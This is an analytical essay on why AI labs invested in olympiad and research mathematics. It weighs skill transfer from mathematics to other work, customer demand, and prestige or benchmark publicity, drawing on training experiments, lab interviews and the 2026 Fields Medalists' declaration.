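OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the olympiad model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He added that one reinforcement learning system was behind three of the company's announcements that week: the olympiad score, a narrow loss to a human in a programming contest, and ChatGPT Agent. The agent ran on an earlier version of the system. If Tworek is right, OpenAI was mostly paying for a general system, and the olympiad was one of several places it tried that system.

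Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, also hoped that the ability to correct errors in proofs would carry over to other fields. In OpenAI's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (April 2026), he pointed out that a proof can take days or weeks of thought and that a single mistake invalidates it, so a model that can write long proofs must be able to notice and fix its own errors. He compared training models on mathematics to teaching it to children who will never write a proof as adults. He also said that OpenAI's training techniques are general and "applied to everything".

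Harmonic's founders counted from the beginning on mathematical skill carrying over to other fields. In an interview with Sequoia Capital before the gold medals, Achim said that people who are very good at mathematics tend to be good at science and engineering too. He was betting that the same would be true of AI, though he didn't expect it to write the world's best history essays. Tenev gave himself as an example. He had studied mathematics up to graduate school and taken perhaps one computer science class, but later found code and contracts easy to pick up.

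These analogies with people are weak evidence. People who do well in mathematics may have been good at reasoning before they started, in which case the mathematics didn't cause their later success. Achim also mentioned that training models on a lot of code improves their scores on reasoning tests. That is better evidence because it is about AI, but it isn't about mathematics.

Google DeepMind fits this explanation less well, at least in 2024. It chose mathematics because mathematical work is easy to check, and AlphaProof could write only Lean, so it couldn't help with other tasks, such as work on a contract. Other subjects could benefit only if its techniques were reused. In 2025 the company switched to a single general model, which Willison considers much more impressive. A general model can apply skills from one subject to another, so the switch is consistent with a growing interest in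 spillover. The switch also meant that people no longer had to translate the problems by hand.

All these statements also serve as publicity. In its announcement, quoted on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI called the olympiad system "part of our main push towards general intelligence". That message is more attractive to customers and investors than saying that three people had built a system for school mathematics contests. OpenAI also gave most of its explanations after it had succeeded.

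A little earlier evidence suggests a narrower aim than the one OpenAI describes now. In 2022, around the time it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI's MathGen team was teaching models to solve high school contest problems. Hunter Lightman, who worked on the team, recalled in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* that the team wanted to improve the models' mathematical reasoning, which was then poor. He may not have mentioned any broader aim.

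OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Its olympiad team had its model write proofs in prose, although proofs in Lean would have been far easier to check. A team that wanted only a medal would have had less reason to choose the harder method. OpenAI therefore probably did believe that techniques developed for mathematics would transfer to other domains. Harmonic probably also believed that skill in mathematics would transfer, since its founders had staked their company on it.

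### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

In most experiments on skill transfer, researchers test a freely downloadable model on several subjects, train it only on mathematics, and then repeat the tests.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate solutions that a larger model had written. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers.

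Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 13.0% to 52.0% with imitation and to 55.7% with reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, imitation lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, imitation lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at about 70%.

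The team also tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not become better at other things. Models trained with reinforcement learning did so more often. To compare them, the team defined a Transferability Index:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

A rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%. If a model's mathematics scores doubled on average and its other scores rose by a quarter, its index would be 25. A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics.

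The index can exaggerate how much of an improvement carries over to other tests when a model starts from a very low score. The version of Qwen3-14B trained with reinforcement learning had an index of about 80 on other reasoning tests, but the index would be about 15 without ACPBench, a planning test on which the untrained model scored 10.7% and the trained one 65.4%. The gain on coding was still large, so the experiment shows that mathematics training can improve a skill people pay for.

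Training on longer solutions seems to help mathematical skill transfer to other kinds of reasoning. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversations. Its score on grade-school word problems rose from 40.7% to 72.4%, but it got worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. They then examined LIMO, a larger model that had learned from only 817 mathematics problems, with long solutions in which the writer stops to check the work. LIMO scored higher than its starting model, by a relative 10.2% on graduate-level science questions and 11.8% on logic questions.

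Zhou and colleagues noticed that LIMO also wrote much longer answers on subjects other than mathematics. The model may therefore have carried over mainly a habit of thinking for longer and checking. Mathematics is convenient for teaching this habit, but a lab could presumably use any hard problems with clear answers.

Two other experiments were less encouraging. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%, with one score rising by 12 points and the other falling by 26. When they instead trained the model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its coding average fell to 29.6%.

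*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. All of them improved on unseen mathematics problems, from grade-school level to the AIME. Their coding and science scores barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This is evidence against the view that training on mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning once models are big enough.

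### Newer experiments

The most informative recent experiment probably repeats Huan and colleagues' work with a second model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train both Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on about 48,000 of the same mathematics problems. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
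|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
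| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same training raised one model's score and lowered the other's on four of the seven tests outside mathematics. Gemma learned much less mathematics than Qwen, so it had less to carry over. That could explain why it gained little elsewhere, but not why its planning and science scores fell.

Some experiments suggest that training in other domains improves mathematics more than training in mathematics improves other domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on data from four domains. Training on any of the four raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test by about 20 points, while its scores on logic and puzzles responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), training on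 puzzles alone raised the share of hard olympiad problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve, given many attempts, from 16% to 36%.

If this pattern holds more widely, a lab that wanted better general reasoning would have had no special need to choose mathematics. However, companies train their models on a great deal of mathematical text before reinforcement learning begins. Practice at almost any kind of reasoning may bring out the mathematical knowledge a model gained from that text, which would make mathematics look unusually easy to improve through training on other subjects.

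Several other papers report small benefits. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that models with 3 and 4 billion parameters kept or slightly improved their general reasoning and coding scores after mathematics training. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a model's other skills better than imitation does, but produces limited gains outside mathematics. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a small model trained only on mathematics scored 2.6 points higher in science with a different way of calculating the reward than with the usual one. The amount of transfer therefore depends partly on the training method.

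Nearly all of these experiments reward final answers, whereas the olympiad models had to write proofs. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because it covers models that learned to prove theorems using textbooks. When the model had to find the relevant material itself, training improved its reasoning about other specialist subjects by 4.5 percentage points and its use of unfamiliar rules by 1.2 points. When it was given fixed passages instead, it did worse than the untrained model on a test of online research. In this case, the model seems to have benefited from learning to look things up and apply them, since proving theorems from supplied material did not help by itself.

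### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how badly some models score before training. Qwen3-14B had not been trained to follow instructions when these experiments began. It scored 11.8% on easy questions about a short passage, and 53.6% after mathematics training. It had probably understood many of the passages already and only learned to answer in the expected form. The planning test has the same problem, since Cheng and colleagues measured the untrained model at 54.3% on ACPBench, about five times the score Huan and colleagues had found.

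The puzzle result in Li and colleagues' experiment also looks weaker on closer inspection. Their untrained model solved only 0.27% of the zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Mathematics training raised this to 21.5%, but code training raised it to 31.2%. A version that could already follow instructions fell from 31.5% to 29.7% after mathematics training. There was still some benefit, since that version improved from 10.1% to 25.0% on another kind of puzzle.

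Cheng and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tries. Training on mathematics favors the strategies that work on mathematics and suppresses the rest. Whether another task benefits depends on which strategies it needs. In a simplified version of their model, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new task is:

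P(works and favored by training) ÷ P(favored by training)

Both probabilities are those of the untrained model on the new task. Suppose it tries algebra 50% of the time, searches through all cases 30% of the time, and works backward from the goal 20% of the time. If mathematics training favors algebra and searching, the model stops working backward and searches 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 37.5% of the time. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% on a task that only a search can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on a task that it can solve only by working backward.

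This would explain how the same training can help one model and hurt another, because the two may tend to use different strategies before training. It assumes that a model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, which real models don't. But when Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts. These strategies may be new, or the model may have rarely used them before.

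Huan and colleagues similarly explain the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning by saying that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts than when it copies another model's solutions. On mathematics problems, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. The imitating model had still become much worse at those tasks, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

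Answer length may also matter. Tan and colleagues, who found almost no transfer, limited answers to 4,096 tokens during training, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 16,384. If much of the transfer comes from a habit of thinking for longer, a low limit would leave less of that habit to learn. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, problems and length of training.

### Do these results apply to the leading labs?

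The experiments are only a rough guide to what happens at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The models are probably much smaller than the labs' own, and the training is short. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, about two passes through their problems. The labs also don't train on mathematics alone. If training on algebra makes a model lose its ability to use software tools, a lab can mix in exercises with tools.

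Cheng and colleagues tried a mixture of this kind. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics, Qwen's CodeContests score rose by 9.2 points, compared with 2.6 for mathematics alone, and its AIME score reached 46.2% instead of 33.1%. Mathematics might contribute something in such a mixture that none of the single-subject experiments can detect.

But the same result counts against skill transfer as a motive. A lab that wanted better code could improve its models more by training them directly on code, which a program can also check automatically. Skill transfer from mathematics is most valuable for tasks that are hard to check, such as legal advice, because direct training on them is difficult. The experiments barely test such tasks, since researchers prefer tests they can score.

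The labs' products show some transfer, but it is hard to say how much. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that models trained heavily on mathematics and code learned to notice mistakes and try again, and to break problems into parts. Both habits are useful almost anywhere. She also considers Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports from web pages. It may have been good because o3, the model behind it, had learned to reason by training on mathematics and code, or because OpenAI had found a way to train it directly on web research. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear which. Toner says researchers understand very little about why some skills carry over and others don't.

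AI's uneven abilities suggest that the transfer of skill from mathematics to other fields has been far from complete. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as "admittedly better at math than essay writing". In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still described mathematics as the field where AI had progressed fastest. If mathematical skill carried over freely, other fields should have kept up better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, Karpathy thinks that ability on tasks nobody can check has to come from weaker methods such as imitation, or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

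In any case, the labs couldn't have relied on these experiments when they decided to work on mathematics. The earliest came out in 2025, at least three years after MathGen started work and at least a year after Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. The labs may have had better evidence of their own. They could easily have compared their models with and without mathematics training, but they have not published such comparisons.

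### What became of the techniques

The clearest public example of technique transfer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. Huan, Li, Tan, Cheng and their colleagues all used it.

Reinforcement learning has to determine how much credit each attempt deserves. Older methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

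credit for an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the four correct attempts.

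The GRPO formula contains nothing specific to mathematics. Li and colleagues used it to train models on logic puzzles and on code, where they rewarded programs that passed their tests. It worked well on both, and the share of one kind of puzzle solved rose from 18% to 94%. This is stronger evidence of spillover than any of the experiments on whether mathematical skill transfers, because the training method worked even in areas where the skill did not transfer.

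OpenAI's work on mathematics seems to have spread in the same way. TechCrunch reports that people now consider MathGen instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models, the core technology behind its agents. 陳, summarizing the article in Chinese, dates the breakthrough to 2023, when OpenAI combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each answer. Customers pay for the agents, so this link is the best argument that mathematics eventually earned OpenAI money.

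Nobody has shown that the work had to start with mathematics, though. OpenAI might have developed the same methods on code. Tworek's remark about a single system is also inconclusive. It shows that the olympiad model and ChatGPT Agent shared training methods, but the general system may have contributed more to the olympiad model than the reverse.

What happened to the new methods behind the 2025 gold medal is also hard to trace. Hsu listed two that she considered general: grading answers that have no single correct form, and making steady progress on a hard problem for hours. She said OpenAI was already applying them beyond mathematics, but they were not in GPT-5. Tworek later promised a general release of a "much better version" of the olympiad model within months, but warned that it would fix only some of the limitations of existing models.

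OpenAI does not appear to have said which released model first used these methods, but olympiad-level mathematics did reach its customers. In July 2025, the best of the publicly available models one group tested scored 13 out of 42 on that year's olympiad, according to The Decoder. A year later, several released models could apparently get full marks on the new problems. To show that this progress spilled over beyond mathematics, OpenAI would need evidence that the olympiad methods also improved the models' other work, such as their reports or legal advice.

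The company's researchers say the work has continued in that direction. In an interview summarized by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki discussed how to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks that are easy to check. This and Bubeck's remark that the techniques are "applied to everything" make it likely that some of the olympiad methods are used elsewhere, though how much they have helped is unknown.

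### Mathematics as an input

If the labs worked on mathematics to improve their general models, demand for those models created derived demand for the work. OpenAI would then have had a commercial reason to do it even if no mathematician paid for a subscription.

A small spillover would have been enough to justify the team's pay. If the olympiad methods made OpenAI's estimated $16 billion research budget 0.1% more productive, they would be worth $16 million a year, slightly more than the high estimate of that pay. A one-in-ten chance of a 1% improvement would have the same expected value.

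This makes the explanation plausible but hard to test, because nobody outside OpenAI could detect an improvement of 0.1%. Researchers could claim a benefit of that size for almost any project. The company's behavior is better evidence.

OpenAI's olympiad team acted as though it cared about benefits for other tasks, both in what first excited it about the technique and in its choice of prose over Lean. It is more doubtful that the company lost interest in mathematics once those benefits ran out. By April 2026 Bubeck considered mathematics below the research level largely used up as a measure of progress, and OpenAI then spent far more on open problems. Running a finished model on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't by itself improve the model at anything else, though the company may have learned something useful about coordinating thousands of agents. Altman said the project was motivated by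 curiosity.

Derived demand also requires an eventual customer. Hsu mentioned users, but she mentioned AGI first. Someone who wants to build AGI because it would be a great achievement, or because it might cure diseases, can value mathematics as a step toward it without thinking about sales. That person would be motivated by the spillover from mathematics, but not by customer demand. OpenAI's researchers probably wanted both to build AGI for such reasons and to sell products, and it is unclear from their interviews which aim mattered more to the managers who approved the budget.

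With those reservations, spillover makes a moderate version of the demand-driven explanation tenable, in which demand for general models influences what labs train on, including subjects that earn nothing themselves. This explanation fits OpenAI best. It fits Harmonic only when combined with expected revenue, because Harmonic had no general product for its mathematics to improve and hoped to find customers in engineering later.

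Derived demand can explain why a lab would work on mathematics at all, but it gives the lab no reason to make a model better at mathematics than at the things customers buy. It therefore does not support the claim that AI advances fastest where customers pay most. By 2026, AI could settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, while customers were still waiting for comparable progress in most of the work they pay for. This suggests that customer demand was not guiding the labs very closely.

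## Did labs pursue mathematics for prestige and benchmark scores?

The labs may also have worked on mathematics because success would make them look good. In benchmark showcasing, a lab pursues a capability so that it can use the test scores to advertise a model's general quality. Prestige is a broader motive, because a famous result raises the standing of a company and its researchers even if nobody can buy the model that produced it.

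Prestige probably influenced labs' decision to pursue mathematics, since OpenAI was showing investors slides about an olympiad gold medal as early as 2021. There is much less evidence that mathematics scores sell models.

### Why mathematics makes good benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models, and mathematics contests are a convenient source of such questions. A contest question fits in a few lines and usually has one right answer. Contests also produce new questions every year, so developers can test a model on problems that weren't in its training data. Wedding planning would be much harder to test, because couples disagree about what makes a good wedding.

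People also know roughly how hard the questions are, because students have already tried them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* rates school contest problems from 1, an easy word problem, to 10, the hardest ever set. AIME problems fall between 2 and 6, and IMO problems between 7 and 9.

When Sequoia Capital interviewed OpenAI's olympiad team, Alexander Wei measured a problem's difficulty by how long a person would take to solve it. A grade-school problem takes someone good at mathematics a few seconds, he said, an IMO problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, and a research result might take the same person 1,500 hours. Someone who can't follow a proof can still understand that a model has progressed from problems that take people seconds to problems that take them hours.

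### From grade-school problems to open problems

Labs have replaced their mathematics tests every year or two. Brown recalled that as late as 2024 every developer releasing a model reported its score on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems OpenAI published in 2021. MATH, a set of 12,500 contest problems also from 2021, was briefly the standard test. Labs then moved to the AIME and the USAMO, the American olympiad, which requires proofs. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with several hundred new problems that can take specialists hours or days but have answers a program can check.

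| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 55% (2021) | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| MATH | 7% (2021) | 95% (o1, 2024) |
| AIME | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 100% (GPT-5.2, 2025) |
| IMO | 28 of 42 (2024) | 42 of 42 (2026) |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | under 2% (2024) | 40% (GPT-5.2, 2025) |

The FrontierMath figure is a year old, and models that have since solved Millennium problems can presumably do far better.

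A test loses its value as an advertisement once every leading model does well on it and the gaps between their scores are small, so a lab that wants to stand out needs a harder test. In mid-2025 Epoch AI combined results from three contests of medium difficulty, with 105 problems in all. The best earlier models had scored 85% and Grok 4 scored 88%. Only four problems had not been solved by any model, and Epoch AI called this kind of test "very nearly saturated".

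The pursuit of prestige and benchmark scores could explain why labs made their models better at mathematics than any ordinary customer needed, which derived demand can't explain. If a lab wants a score to show that its model is better than rival models, it always needs a test that those rivals still fail.

Since the olympiad, labs have moved on to problems that nobody has solved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it evaluates its models on open research problems during development, and that it found its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. Open problems make an impressive test because there is no human score to compare against. They are also slow because, as Brown pointed out, the test takes a month if a model needs that long to think about a problem.

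### Who pays for the tests

Some labs have paid outsiders for mathematics tests. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and owns them. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark without mentioning this, and disclosed OpenAI's support on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around then, and acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

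OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score isn't strong evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power.

The lab could have commissioned the test for research, publicity or both. Labs need hard questions to find out whether their methods are working, but they can do that without publishing the scores. Announcing a score at a product launch is publicity, and the score is more persuasive if the test appears to come from an independent group.

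The next year, xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4's mathematics. Epoch AI kept editorial control and called some of the charts in xAI's launch post misleading. The charts included AIME scores for a version of Grok 4 that could run Python programs, although students have to solve the problems by hand. One problem is to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. No model had solved it without running code, but a short program can try all of the roughly 387 million triples.

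xAI also graded its own USAMO proofs, and reported a score of 62%. Epoch AI noted that companies often did this and that none of them met the ideal standard, in which outsiders grade the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. Grok 4's score of 12% on the 2025 IMO came from grading of that kind by the group MathArena. The score rose to 21% when MathArena repeated the test with a prompt that xAI had used in training. The two contests are about equally hard, though xAI's USAMO result came from Grok 4 Heavy, a stronger version that MathArena couldn't test.

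xAI chose the most flattering test conditions, which suggests that it cared how its scores looked. But it also paid for a report that it couldn't edit, which a company interested only in appearances probably wouldn't have done. xAI may have wanted to learn about its model's weaknesses, or may have expected readers to trust an independent report more than its own charts.

### Do the scores sell models?

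Someone at these companies evidently expected mathematics scores to impress people, but it isn't clear that those people were customers. A famous test could help persuade a buyer, as Rosenberg's account of basic research suggests. Scientific American, reporting on OpenAI's gold-medal score, described the skills the olympiad requires as precisely those needed for artificial general intelligence. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's chatbot must be good at everything.

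However, a business that wants help with code can learn more from coding tests than from mathematics scores. Even one mathematics score doesn't reliably predict another, since Grok 4 led on medium-hard contests but did poorly on the IMO. OpenAI's gold medal in July 2025 advertised the company and perhaps its future products, but customers could only subscribe to a weaker model because OpenAI held back the one that earned the medal.

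As with spillover, a small effect would have been enough to pay for the olympiad project. About 62,500 people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT would cover the high estimate of the team's pay in a year. The labs don't appear to have published any evidence of such an effect, so whether showcasing benchmark scores earned them any money is unknown. The wish to showcase scores does explain fairly well why the labs favored ever harder tests.

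### The investor slides and the race to announce

The best early evidence of prestige as a motive comes from Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia Capital. She told OpenAI's olympiad team in 2025 that an IMO gold medal had been "on the slides" when Sam Altman pitched the company to her firm in 2021. The pitch came a year before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had little revenue, and four years before the medal, so the story can't simply be an explanation invented after OpenAI had succeeded.

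The evidence is still thin, because Huang was recalling the slides four years later, in a friendly conversation with people who had just won, and she didn't say what the slide was for. Altman may have presented the medal as an achievement that would make OpenAI famous, or as a milestone by which investors could judge its progress toward general intelligence. Either way, he seems to have expected investors to care about it.

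OpenAI's researchers had been thinking about the medal too. Wei recalled that in his first week at the company, Brown asked him when a model would win gold.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement of its score in July 2025 suggests that it badly wanted to be first. Critics said that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, to keep attention on the students. OpenAI announced on the day of the ceremony, two days before Google DeepMind. One of the contest's graders said colleagues generally found this rude and inappropriate. Brown replied that OpenAI had not been working with the IMO, that one organizer had asked it to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

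If Brown is right, OpenAI broke no promise. But it chose to announce its score before the IMO could confirm it, whereas Google DeepMind waited for confirmation. That is good evidence that OpenAI valued the publicity once it had the result, but weaker evidence that it started the project for publicity.

### Prizes

Prize money can't have been much of a motive for the large labs. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced a $10 million fund for AI mathematics, including $5 million for the first publicly shared model to perform at the level of an IMO gold medalist. The $5 million prize was about equal to the high estimate of what the final push cost OpenAI in pay. But OpenAI kept its model private, so it couldn't qualify.

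Pursuing the Millennium Prize made even less financial sense, since the prize wouldn't have covered the cost of computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. Gizmodo quotes an X user who thought OpenAI had needed a headline about its AI solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics "before someone else got credit". The user had no inside knowledge, but rumors of rival solutions did prompt OpenAI to start the project.

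A prize can matter to a company that doesn't want the money. When the Clay Mathematics Institute published its list of prize problems in 2000, it told the public which problems were the most important. That made solving one newsworthy, and reporters didn't need anyone to explain why Navier–Stokes was a big achievement.

### Hiring and the freedom to choose projects

Prestige can also help a lab hire. On July 23, 2026, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI. Ryu had already moved to OpenAI, and Alpöge was working at Anthropic. Months earlier, the mathematician Michael Harris had complained in *No Unicorns*, published in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, that the AI industry was hiring away his colleagues a few at a time. He compared their departures to the early death counts in a plague.

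Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is ambiguous evidence that labs pursued mathematics for prestige. OpenAI may have gained prestige by hiring him, but he joined its safety division and didn't go there to prove theorems. According to Nichols's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026), he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks a lab is the best place to work on it. AI companies were also hiring stars in other fields. Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. The 2026 hires came too late to explain the investments of 2024, unless the labs were already hoping for them.

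The freedom to work on mathematics could more plausibly help a lab keep the researchers it already had. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked whether scientists accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to do science, for example by publishing their results. Comparing different scientists' salaries can't answer this, because the most capable scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

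Suppose one biologist can earn $100,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $78,000 in one that allows it, while a more capable biologist can earn $140,000 or $109,000. Each would give up 22% of their salary to be able to publish. But if the first takes the job that forbids publishing and the second takes the one that allows it, the biologist who can publish earns $9,000 more, so comparing their salaries makes it look as though freedom to publish comes with higher pay.

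Stern solved this problem by studying biologists who had several job offers at once and comparing each person's offers. Jobs that allowed more science paid less, and being able to publish lowered the pay by about 20% to 25%. This difference appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person, as we would expect from the example.

An AI lab could benefit in the same way from letting researchers choose projects they find exciting. Brown described this freedom as one of the nice things about OpenAI. If each of the three members of the olympiad team was worth $10 million a year, the deliberately high figure used earlier, and would accept 20% less pay for such freedom, OpenAI would save $6 million a year, more than the $5 million in pay that the final push would have cost.

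The sum is only an illustration, because biologists looking for jobs more than twenty years ago may be a poor guide to AI researchers. The olympiad team also had only part of the freedom that Stern studied. It could publish its model's proofs, but Brown said it probably couldn't share much detail about the techniques. A medal might partly make up for this, since it shows the field what researchers can do without revealing their methods. If so, contests are especially attractive to companies that keep their methods secret.

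### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It says that "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark" harms mathematics and the people who practice it. Tao signed it and posted it on his blog. More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16.

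The medalists argue mainly that solving problems is a means to understanding. Famous problems are useful to mathematicians because solving them has usually produced new methods, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify for years until students can learn them from textbooks. A company that wants only the answer can skip this process. The declaration adds that companies rush to announce their solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work they used.

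The Navier–Stokes result was a good example of that last complaint. According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled to see it solved but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

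The declaration is weaker evidence of the labs' motives than its list of signatories suggests. The signatories are experts on mathematics, but they offer no documents or conversations showing why the companies chose the subject. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, likewise describes a race to solve high-profile problems to demonstrate what the models can do, but doesn't quote anyone at a lab saying so. Tao, however, knows the companies fairly well. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, which he now called "that infamous advertisement".

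OpenAI says it tests models on open problems during development, which confirms part of the charge that labs pursued mathematics for prestige and benchmark scores. But a benchmark can be used to measure a model or to advertise it. A company can measure a model on a famous problem without publishing the solution, but publishing it doesn't prove that the company wanted attention, because mathematicians would have been even angrier if it had kept the proof secret.

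### How the labs and other mathematicians responded

Ten days after the declaration, OpenAI announced that it was working with an independent advisory group on how to review and communicate its results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company's new model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, was one of the group's nine members. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the group originally grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration. He adds that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing limiting what they can say, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

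The advisers don't seem to have influenced OpenAI much. Their first recommendation was that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models, according to a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had founded the month before. On October 6 OpenAI released its hundreds of papers anyway. The association called this "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". OpenAI may have done much of the work before it received the advice, but it could still have held the papers back.

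Ten days later, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Anthropic did not stop either, and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks after the declaration.

The labs probably weren't mainly seeking the admiration of mathematicians, or they would have been more careful not to offend them. Either they cared more about impressing others, such as investors and reporters, or they had reasons to continue that had little to do with prestige.

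Many mathematicians admire the work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to the October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one result as "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two completely different problems. Others find AI useful. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Claude had taken half an hour to solve a problem that had stumped him. He was relieved to be spared a dead end, but also disconcerted.

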